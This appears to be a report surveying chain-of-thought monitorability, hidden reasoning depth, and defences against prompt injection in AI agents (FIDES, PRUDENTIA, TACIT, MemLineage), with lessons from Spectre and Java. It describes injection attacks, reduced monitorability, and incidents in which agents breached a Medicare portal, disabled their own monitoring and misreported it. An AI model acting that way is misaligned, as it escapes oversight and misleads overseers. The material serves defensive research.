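OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In the main tests, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. These monitors did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap was smaller for longer chains of thought. OpenAI found that most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw both reasoning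 and actions generally did worse.

Astra could also do far more than GPT-5.6 Sol without a chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute measured Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Subramani found a similar contrast on questions that link several facts, where each step needs the answer to the one before. Sol did badly on every question in a selected set, while Astra's results ranged from good to bad. Subramani selected these examples to be instructive, so they are more useful as illustrations than as a measurement of the difference. The institute's result is stronger evidence, but it covers only mathematics, and half an hour of a person's work on a maths problem may not correspond to half an hour of planning.

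It is unclear how much of this is due to the architecture. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain this. But OpenAI's statement does not cover the ability to work without a chain of thought, which rose along with that control. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Separating these explanations would require comparing two models that differ only in depth.

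OpenAI released Astra because alignment tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. The test results are evidence of how Astra tends to behave, while monitoring is meant to catch the times it violates these restrictions.

### Depth, faithfulness and harm

An upper bound on depth gives the most hidden steps a network could take, which may be more than it uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program needs only the architecture, so it gives the same figure for a trained model and for one with random weights. Training can also change what a model does with its depth. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that teaches a model to do in a single pass reasoning that it would otherwise write out in several steps. The model then writes less, but its depth stays the same. Something similar may have happened with Astra. If the estimate of two or three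 times is right, its horizon on mathematics grew much more than its depth.

A network's depth rules out a harmful plan only if the plan needs more steps than the network can take unseen. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to be true of some of the worst cases, such as a plan to gain power later by behaving well in training, because developing a strategy seems to take many dependent steps. This is plausible, but nobody has worked out how many steps such a plan needs. A model could also spread the work over many passes, as long as what it wrote in between didn't reveal the plan.

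Readable text may also be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives differ from those that produced the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. The tokens were readable by Sheffield and colleagues' test, but a monitor could not tell from them what had influenced the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the related point that a readable intermediate is a snapshot of a computation and may not explain how the model reached it.

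Many harmful actions require very little depth. Forwarding a confidential message, for example, is mostly copying. Sheffield and colleagues accept that models can do some bad things without much hidden reasoning.

NLS depth also does not measure parallel computation. If a thousand deep agents exchanged internal states instead of text, their combined hidden computation would be enormous, but the longest chain might be little longer than one agent's over the same time. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total number of arithmetic operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

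### Proposals to disclose depth

Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, want developers to publish the NLS depth of their general-purpose models. They separately propose that companies share how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning and hidden communication between models. Specialised systems such as image generators would be exempt.

To protect trade secrets, a company could report its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design, measuring both the same way. For example, five times the depth of Gemma 3 1B would be about 9,800 steps. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 had this form, but GPT-4's design is secret. If part of a network inflated the figure without contributing to reasoning, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the company could justify leaving that part out by disclosing only how much computation it does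 and how many learned weights it uses. The company could give this information to an outside evaluator instead of the public.

A single depth figure would not be enough for a model with a variable number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth in use the most important, but would also like to know the typical range and the greatest depth at which the model still works well. They want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a deeper one, because the shallower model might learn things it could not have developed while people were reading its reasoning.

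Disclosing a model's depth does not limit it, since a company could report a depth of a million and release the model anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, with careful technical specifications, for keeping chains of thought monitorable. Such a standard could include a maximum NLS depth, which a developer can check before paying for a training run. But a cap alone would allow a model that fits more reasoning into the same number of layers, so the standard would also need to test what trained models can do without writing out their reasoning.

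## Experiments with agents under capability and information-flow limits

Most experiments with restricted agents limit the agent's tool calls rather than its network, because a limit on the network's depth would not stop the mailbox assistant from forwarding a message. Theorems about labels and capabilities show what such an agent cannot do if their assumptions hold, but not how much useful work it can still do. Since 2025, researchers have measured this by giving agents the same tasks with and without restrictions.

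### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel service, the messaging app Slack, and an office workspace with email and a calendar. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel with good reviews. It also has 36 injection tasks, which are attacker goals, such as getting invited to the company's Slack.

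An attack plants an injection task in data the agent will read. Costa and colleagues used the Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and the planted text tells the agent which ones to call. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. A program checks each run to compute two scores. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completed, and the attack success rate is the share of injection tasks it carried out.

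Both scores contain errors. Costa and colleagues read through the successful attacks and found that one Slack test counts a forbidden tool call as a success even if a policy blocks it before it runs. Other attacks only create a calendar event with no participants, which leaks nothing, or make the agent recommend a particular hotel. They excluded these cases, which reduced the number of successful attacks on an unprotected agent from 160 to 152. Excluding the hotel attack is debatable because a user might act on the recommendation, but they do not claim that their system prevents it.

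The utility score can count lucky guesses as successes. One of the test agents could not read any untrusted data, yet with GPT-4o it completed 43% of the travel tasks, all of which require such data. It sometimes guessed the right hotel, and in a banking task it correctly guessed that the only payment on 1 January was for a New Year's gift. Small differences in utility between two systems therefore mean little.

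### The dual-model pattern and FIDES

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The planner chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text, which goes to an isolated model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the text in variables, and the planner refers to them by name. CaMeL and FIDES both build on this dual-model pattern.

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, published FIDES in May 2025. It hides only what it has to. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's conversation. If adding the field would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do three things with the variable:

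- pass it to a tool unread;
- ask the isolated model a question about it, and receive the answer in a new variable;
- reveal its contents, which makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

To summarise the Project X emails, the planner searches the mailbox and receives the emails as variables. It has the isolated model summarise them, then sends the variable holding the summary to the manager. Because the planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, the software can allow the request even if one email came from a stranger. An instruction planted in an email might still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it cannot add a recipient.

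Before each tool call, FIDES checks a policy for that tool. Payments, password changes and file deletions require a trusted conversation. The agent can send a message if the conversation is trusted, or if every recipient is already permitted to read the contents and the message contains no untrusted link. Adding people to a calendar event requires both a trusted conversation and permitted recipients. If a call fails the check, the software reports the failure to the planner, which can try another way.

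### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

How much an agent can do without reading untrusted text depends on whether its task is data-dependent, as Costa and colleagues define the term. The Project X summary is data-independent because the same steps (searching, summarising and sending) work whatever the emails contain.

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. This task is data-dependent, because some mailboxes call for an event and others do not. FIDES can handle it as follows:

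1. The planner fetches the emails, which arrive as variables.
2. It asks the isolated model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. It reveals the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable.

The revealed answer makes the conversation untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may still allow the event. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can decide whether the event appears and what it says, but cannot make the planner call a different tool. Costa and colleagues left such typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks did not need them. The results therefore concern the hidden variables and the policies.

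They classify 95% of the workspace tasks and 90% of the travel tasks as data-independent, compared with about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A defence against planted instructions has to stop the agent from following instructions in an untrusted file, however good the model is.

### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

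With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no protection. FIDES with its policies switched off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from revealing a hidden variable and following the instructions in it. Tool Filter, a defence in which the model decides at the start which tools the task needs, allowed 20. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent. The policy check alone was therefore enough to stop these attacks, while the hidden variables let the agent do more work under the same policies.

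The completion rates show this clearly. These are the figures for OpenAI's o1 when nobody was attacking, with an average across the four environments:

| Tasks completed (%) | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
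| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 79.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 84.0 | 44.4 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With its policies on, FIDES scores about 23 points lower than the basic agent with o1 and about 34 points lower with GPT-4o. Hiding the variables alone lowers the GPT-4o score by 23.7 points. Costa and colleagues emphasise a loss of only 6.3 points, but that figure is for o1 with the policies off, when FIDES still allows attacks.

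Some of this loss is unavoidable under the policies, and some comes from the planner's mistakes. In one Slack task, the planner fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made its conversation untrusted, and in others it confused the names of variables. Better models make fewer such mistakes. In travel, FIDES with policies completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. Travel is the only environment where the basic agent did better than FIDES under the policies, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks.

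SPA, Girrens and Wang's plan-checking system, lost a similar amount on AgentDojo. The two results are not directly comparable, but both systems lost substantial performance in exchange for their guarantees.

Occasionally the agent found a legitimate way around an obstacle. One banking task asks it to change the user's password if it sees a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but the amounts were trusted, and the agent judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone. The agent's conversation stayed trusted, so the policy allowed the password change.

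### Counting the approvals

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argued that such comparisons overstate how much restrictions reduce an agent's performance. In practice, many agents without information-flow control ask a person before they do anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, can read files without asking but requests approval for most other tool calls. The benchmark scores left out these requests, so the unprotected agent got credit for tasks that would have needed a person's approval, while the protected agent had to complete its tasks without approval.

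Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals for both. Let v be the number of tool calls in a run that need a person's approval. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only for calls that fail the policy check. TCR@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human approvals. The approval load is the sum of v over all completed tasks.

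PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES whose planner can see the policy for each tool and the current label of its own conversation. Before the planner reveals a variable, it should explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or read the data without asking if it expects no consequential calls. PRUDENTIA adds a planning tool, an endorsement option and new prompts, but it checks each call against the policies with the same software as FIDES. A bad plan can therefore waste the user's time or fail the task, but it cannot get a forbidden call past the check unless the user endorses the data or approves the call.

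| Model | Agent | TCR@0 (%) | Completed with unlimited approvals (%) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Basic with labels | 38.4 | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 42.5 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 43.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
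| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, the older kind of comparison would compare the basic agent's 72.3% with 57.1% for FIDES, an apparent loss of 15 points. But FIDES is ahead by 22 points when neither agent may ask for approval, and by almost seven when both may ask without limit. The argument is convincing for a company whose agents already ask permission. Someone who lets an unprotected agent run without approvals, and accepts the risk, would still lose usefulness by switching to FIDES.

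PRUDENTIA needs a capable planner. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES and needed three times as many approvals. With GPT-5, it completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves every call in a successful run and would stop any call that came from an attack. They did not measure whether AgentDojo attacks succeed, but argue from this assumption and the system's design that none do. Real users who see many requests may start approving them without reading, which is a reason to reduce the number of requests. The approval load excludes failed runs, in which agents often repeated calls that broke the policy, so a real user would probably see more requests than these figures suggest.

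The PRUDENTIA experiments measured attacks on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. The agent must comment on or vote for posts on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, where some posts contain planted instructions. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab tests and 36% to 61% of Reddit tests, depending on the model. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. But commenting and voting are data-independent, so WASP does not test cases where hiding text interferes with the task.

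Planning around policies also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, an average workspace task cost 1.0 cent for the basic agent with labels, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

### TACIT

In TACIT, which Odersky and colleagues published in March 2026, the agent acts by writing short Scala programs with tracked capabilities. If the compiler rejects a program, the model receives the error and can try again. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library, which grants access to a named folder, list of commands or list of hosts.

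Text from files marked as secret arrives in a wrapper that only pure functions can process. If the program prints wrapped text, the user's screen shows the text but the agent receives only a row of asterisks. The agent can still work with secrets by passing them to a second model, which runs locally and returns a wrapped answer. For example, the agent could have a confidential incident report summarised for the user without seeing the report or the summary.

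TACIT reverses the roles in FIDES, which trusts the planner and assumes that planted text may manipulate the isolated model. TACIT instead trusts the local model and assumes that the planner, which runs on another company's servers, may try to steal the secrets. The wrapper stays on between requests, so the agent still cannot read a secret it handled in an earlier one.

To test this, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. Some attacks imitated system messages or claimed that the secrets were only test data, and others supplied Scala code that would read the secrets. In another 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five of these asked for the secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model ran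 all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper.

With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials (98.5% were secure), both after malicious requests, and MiniMax leaked them in 11 (91.6% were secure), three of them after planted attacks. Sonnet resisted every planted attack without the wrapper, so those 120 trials could not show whether the wrapper made a difference for that model. The argument for TACIT rests mainly on its type system, which treats a program the same way whichever model wrote it. The trials are a useful check that the implementation has no obvious hole.

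Sonnet gave correct answers in 99.2% of the 120 trials with ordinary tasks when the wrapper was on and 83.3% when it was off. MiniMax did so in 90.0% and 88.3%, respectively. Sonnet scored lower without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack instead of finishing the task, so the difference is not evidence that the wrapper made it more able.

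Odersky and colleagues also tested whether writing Scala makes an agent worse at ordinary work. On tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with standard tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs, usually only once or twice. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems. Neither benchmark tests whether agents protect secrets, so these results measure the effect of using Scala and provide little evidence about the effect of a strict policy.

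In more than 900 AgentDojo trials for each of two models, TACIT blocked every attack but one. In that trial, a user asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the attacker's words in the answer as a successful attack. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so this was not a failure of the type system.

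Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility in these tests as comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous for o4-mini. With that model, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four environments, and far fewer in the workspace (52.9% to 81.4%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro the two systems were close, except in travel, where TACIT completed 64.3% of tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

### Labels, policies and permitted harm

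A perfect score against AgentDojo's attacks depends partly on how the labels were chosen. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also ensured that the labels covered every attack in the test. A company that deploys such a system has no list of future attacks, so it would have to decide, for example, whether to trust email from a colleague, whose account an attacker might have taken over.

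The authors also wrote the policies. In FIDES, the policy for payments checks whether the planner chose the call in a trusted conversation, but not where the account number came from. If Ann asks the agent to pay a bill, the isolated model can copy the account number from a forged bill into a variable, and the planner can pass it to the payment tool without reading it. The policy allows this payment. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could require trusted arguments as well, but then the agent could not pay any bill that came from an untrusted source.

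FIDES and PRUDENTIA treat answers to the user as harmless. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a link to reset a password, and the mailbox contains two emails about it, one from the service's domain and one from an AOL address. In the run that Kolluri and colleagues describe, PRUDENTIA picked the right email. If it had picked the other, no policy would have stopped it from giving the user the wrong link.

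Both systems also rely on the planner to act in the user's interest. The policy allows any payment in a trusted conversation, so it would not block a payment from a planner that misread the request or had harmful aims of its own. TACIT keeps secrets from a hostile planner, but such a planner could still misuse the capabilities it has. In the airline test, for instance, the agent's programs can cancel reservations, and the compiler checks that a program is allowed to do this but not that the customer asked for it.

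None of the AgentDojo experiments used attackers who adapted to the defence. This matters most for defences that rely on a model's judgement, such as Tool Filter. Kolluri and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others in which adaptive attackers defeated a combination of two such defences every time and broke 12 more almost as easily. Clever wording cannot get a forbidden call past a fixed policy check, but an attacker who understood the policy would look for something harmful that it permits, such as the forged bill. A benchmark with a fixed list of goals tests few such attacks.

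### Labels that survive in memory

Many agents keep notes between conversations. Suppose the mailbox assistant summarises a supplier's document on Monday and saves the summary. On Thursday, in a new conversation, it finds the summary while working on something else. If the software did not save the label along with the text, any of the document's instructions that survived in the summary now look like the assistant's own notes.

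Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, criticise FIDES for losing labels in this way, although they did not run it. The gap does not seem fundamental. In the formal description of FIDES, data that a tool writes to storage keeps its label, so an implementation could save the labels too. Tests on AgentDojo would not have exposed the problem, because none of its tasks spans more than one session, which Ouyang and Hou confirmed by checking every task.

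MemLineage signs each note and records which earlier notes or documents it came from. Signatures alone do not solve the problem, because the assistant did write the summary. MemLineage also gives each link between a note and its source a weight that estimates how much the source influenced the note. If the weight is above a threshold, the note inherits the source's untrusted label. The assistant can still use an untrusted note to answer questions, but the software blocks any sensitive action that relies on it.

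In scripted tests of three kinds of attack on memory, signatures stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. The script set the attacks and the weights in advance, so the result confirms that the mechanism works when the weights are right. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Ouyang and Hou also tested six pairs of AgentDojo's banking tasks on an agent they had deliberately made easy to fool. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none with it. The agent completed two of the six user tasks without a defence, and four with a version of MemLineage that replaces an attacker's account number with the correct one from a trusted bill. The trusted bill came from the benchmark's own answers, so a real system would need another reliable source, such as the bank's invoice records.

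The weights are the weak point because they shrink with each round of summarising. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a planted instruction therefore loses its untrusted label after five rounds. An attack also gets through if the assistant fails to record a source. Stricter settings stopped both attacks in the scripted tests, but one of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded source. It would also stop the assistant from sending an email based on a reminder the user had saved directly.

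*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that reads the log after an agent has finished and tries to work out which outside data influenced which sensitive action, including across sessions. It does not block any actions. It first looks for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action without the outside data.

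Researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, in half of which outside data influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES, which they used as a detector, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, no better than chance. On two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

Cai and colleagues object that FIDES treats a path from an outside source to a sensitive action as proof of influence. This is a fair criticism of a detector, but FIDES is meant to prevent harm, so it is enough that the data *could* have influenced the action. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result makes an agent upload its research to an attacker's website. They count this as a case that FIDES misses because none of the result's text appears in the upload. Under the policies Costa and colleagues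 describe, however, reading the result would make the agent's conversation untrusted, and the software could refuse the upload without determining what caused it.

NeuroTaint takes about a quarter of a second per run and can help an owner trace a leak or find an incorrect label. Because it works from the log, it detects a leak only after the message has been sent.

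## The record of deployed systems

Outside experiments, all kinds of attackers try to get around restrictions for years, and developers can drop the restrictions they find too burdensome. AI agents have not been widely used for long, so most of the long-run evidence comes from older software, especially web browsers and the Java programming language.

### Spectre and site isolation

Most web pages include programs, usually in JavaScript, that run on the visitor's computer. Browsers used to run programs from different websites in the same process, which is a running program with its own area of memory. The processor and the operating system keep processes apart, but only the programming language separated the websites' programs within a process. JavaScript does this by giving a program no way to refer to memory outside its own data.

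*Spectre Attacks* (2018), by Paul Kocher and colleagues, showed that this was not enough. They wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the memory of the browser process running it. Suppose a script has a list of ten items and asks for item 1,000, which would lie in another site's data:

1. The language's safety check compares 1,000 with the length of the list. Fetching the length takes time, so the processor guesses that the check will pass and carries on.
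2. On that guess, it reads the forbidden value and uses it to choose a second location to read, this time in the script's own data.
3. The length arrives and the check fails, so the processor discards both results. But a copy of the second location stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The script times how long it takes to read each part of its own data. The fastest part was in the cache, and its position reveals the forbidden value.

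*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik et al., 2019) explains how a correct processor can leak data. It distinguishes the visible state, which includes the memory and registers that a program can read, from the hidden state, which also includes the cache. Two hidden states can have the same visible state but differ in how long the next read takes, so a program with a clock can tell them apart. A proof that a language isolates two programs covers only the visible state. It assumes that programs can observe nothing else, and the Spectre attacks showed that this assumption is false.

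Mcilroy and colleagues, who work at Google, built demonstration attacks in several languages. The one in JavaScript leaked more than ten bytes a second with a coarse clock, enough for a 16-character password in under two seconds. Making clocks coarser slows an attacker down, but a program can amplify a tiny timing difference until any clock detects it. They also tried to repair V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured the cost on a benchmark called Octane:

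| Repair | What it addresses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier instruction at every branch | Wrong guesses about safety checks | 2.8× |
| Rerouting of indirect jumps | Wrong guesses about where a jump leads | 1.52× |
| Masking of list positions | Reads beyond the end of a list | 10% |
| Masking of all reads that depend on a check | Those reads, and reads of the wrong type of data | 19% |

None of these repairs was complete. Mcilroy and colleagues prove that the last one is correct in their model of a processor. But its protective instructions have no effect in an ordinary run, so they look redundant, and an engineer improving V8's compiler accidentally removed some of them. Mcilroy and colleagues found no effective software repair for one variant of Spectre, in which the processor reads a location before an earlier write to it has taken effect.

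Chrome therefore stopped relying on the language to keep sites apart. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the new design, in which each process that displays pages handles only one site. A more trusted process controls which data each of them receives. A malicious script may still read everything in its own process, but most of the sensitive data from other sites is no longer there. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code, increases memory use by 9% to 13% and slows page loading by up to 2.25%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, it became the default on desktop in Chrome 67 and, for sites where users log in, on Android in Chrome 77. Mozilla started a similar project for Firefox in April 2018. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze considered process separation the only way to provide the necessary protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

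Reis and colleagues rely on the operating system to keep processes apart, but some attacks of this family can cross between processes or into the kernel. Stopping those attacks requires further changes to hardware and operating systems. Pages can also include images and scripts from other sites, so site isolation does not protect those files.

Spectre matters for agents whose programs run in a restricted language. If a program in Scala's safe mode shared a process with confidential files and had a precise enough clock, the type system might not keep the files secret. A designer can avoid this by running the program in a separate process. Spectre only lets a program read memory, so a program without a reference to the mailer still cannot send mail. But it might find a password, which anyone who knows it can use.

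### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager failed mainly because few people used it. It dates from Java 1.0, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets. Local code could use any resource, while applets could not access files or open network connections freely. From Java 1.2, the manager treated all code as untrusted by default, and users granted each body of code specific permissions.

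When a program tried a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, the manager checked the permissions of all the code that had led to it. This defended against confused deputies, because untrusted code could not get a trusted library to open a file on its behalf. It also meant that an application needed every permission its libraries used. A library could make the manager check only the library's own permissions, but the rules for doing this safely were complicated.

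OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which proposed retiring the Security Manager, reports that developers who only wanted to limit which files a program could read also had to list everything else the program did. The manager blocked anything not listed, and there was no way to grant every permission except one. The easiest solution was often to grant `AllPermission`, which removed the protection. The checks were also slow, so Java left the manager off by default for programs started from the command line. After 25 years, only a handful of applications shipped with a policy limiting their own operations.

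Java's Security Manager was also hard to maintain. Java's libraries contained hundreds of permission checks, and some permissions allowed operations that were safe individually but unsafe in combination. According to OpenJDK, the manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list, or prevent attacks like Spectre. OpenJDK's proposal emphasises the work of maintaining the manager and its lack of use, but attackers also repeatedly escaped from the applet sandbox in the early 2010s, so the checks themselves were unsound.

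Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* reports that the manager no longer works as of version 24 of Java's development kit. Oracle recommends containers, virtual machines and the operating system's own sandboxes instead. These restrict a whole program from outside, so nobody has to work out which library needs which permission. They are also coarser, because a container that lets a mail program use the network cannot limit that access to one part of the program.

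### Capability systems in use

Most programmers still work on systems without capabilities, but several capability systems are in use outside the laboratory. In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for that resource. In tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers who already controlled one part of a helicopter's mission computer running seL4 could not reach the rest. seL4's proofs have held within their assumptions, but they don't cover timing, so it needs separate defences against attacks like Spectre. It is used more in specialised equipment than in ordinary computers.

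In Google's operating system Fuchsia, each program has only the references that other programs give it. Google began installing it on Nest Hub smart displays in 2021, but its phones still run Android. Fuchsia has no proof comparable to seL4's, so its guarantee depends more on ordinary testing and review.

CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer, the value a program uses to refer to memory, carries the range it covers and the operations it allows, and the hardware blocks any other use. This stops many common memory errors in existing C and C++ programs, but the need for new processors and recompiled software has slowed adoption. In 2022, Arm made a prototype, Morello, mainly for researchers. CHERI's rules apply to the state visible to programs, so they do not by themselves prevent leaks through the cache.

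WebAssembly, a compact format for programs written in other languages, has spread much further, and all the major browsers run it. A WebAssembly module starts without access to files or the network. Like eBPF programs in the Linux kernel, it can call only the functions its host provides. Spectre attacks did not break that restriction, but they could expose other data in the same process. Mcilroy and colleagues also built such attacks in WebAssembly, and masking its memory accesses as a defense made programs 10% to 20% slower.

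WebAssembly may have succeeded partly because a module lists the functions it needs and fails before it starts if the host does not supply one. In Java, by contrast, a developer might discover a missing permission only when the program reached the operation that needed it.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts for agents

Coding agents need firm limits because many run commands on a developer's own computer. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), its coding agent was close to read-only by default, since it asked the user to approve every file write and shell command.

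The software enforces the pause before each command, whatever the model tries to do, but the protection also depends on the person who answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It describes two ways to avoid the prompts. One is a setting that skips them all, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The other is a built-in sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

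A network allowlist names the only servers that a sandboxed program may contact, and it takes work to get right. If the agent has to download a software library, the list must include the server that hosts it, and the next project may need a different server. Data can also leak through an allowed server that accepts uploads, because the list restricts where the agent sends data but not what it sends. Removing network access completely, as OpenAI does for the programs in its JavaScript feature, avoids this problem but leaves more for the approved tools to do.

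Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not show that users approve them without reading. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, people in that test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results undermine the assumption in the PRUDENTIA experiments that a person would stop every call that came from an attack, but they support the experiments' aim of asking for fewer approvals.

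In auto mode, a classifier judges actions in the user's place. It stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), far more than the people did, and did equally well in long sessions, but it still let 116 through. If an agent tried ten dangerous commands and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 11%, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The misses are probably not independent, and few agents make ten such attempts. Still, the classifier is a learned guard and doesn't provide the guarantee that a sandbox gives for actions it makes impossible.

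### Three incidents in 2026

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. On 19 June the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

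A limit on the agency's side failed because the portal had a vulnerability. It is less clear what role architectural limits played on OpenAI's side. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, but those can include training and filters as well as architectural limits. It could also reach the portal over the network. An allowlist might not have helped, because the portal publishes statistics on the subject the agent was researching, so a sensible list could have included it. In that case, OpenAI would have needed a narrower restriction, such as a tool that could only request published tables.

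The other cases involve monitoring inside OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair. Its reason was an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of Slack. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's connection to a monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

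In both cases, the access the agent had for ordinary work mistakenly let it change the monitoring, so it did not have to defeat it. James Anderson had already required that a security monitor be tamper-proof in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. OpenAI is working to make it harder for models to disable monitoring and is investigating why they try. A designer can protect the monitoring without first working out why models try to disable it, by keeping the monitor's code and settings out of the agent's reach.

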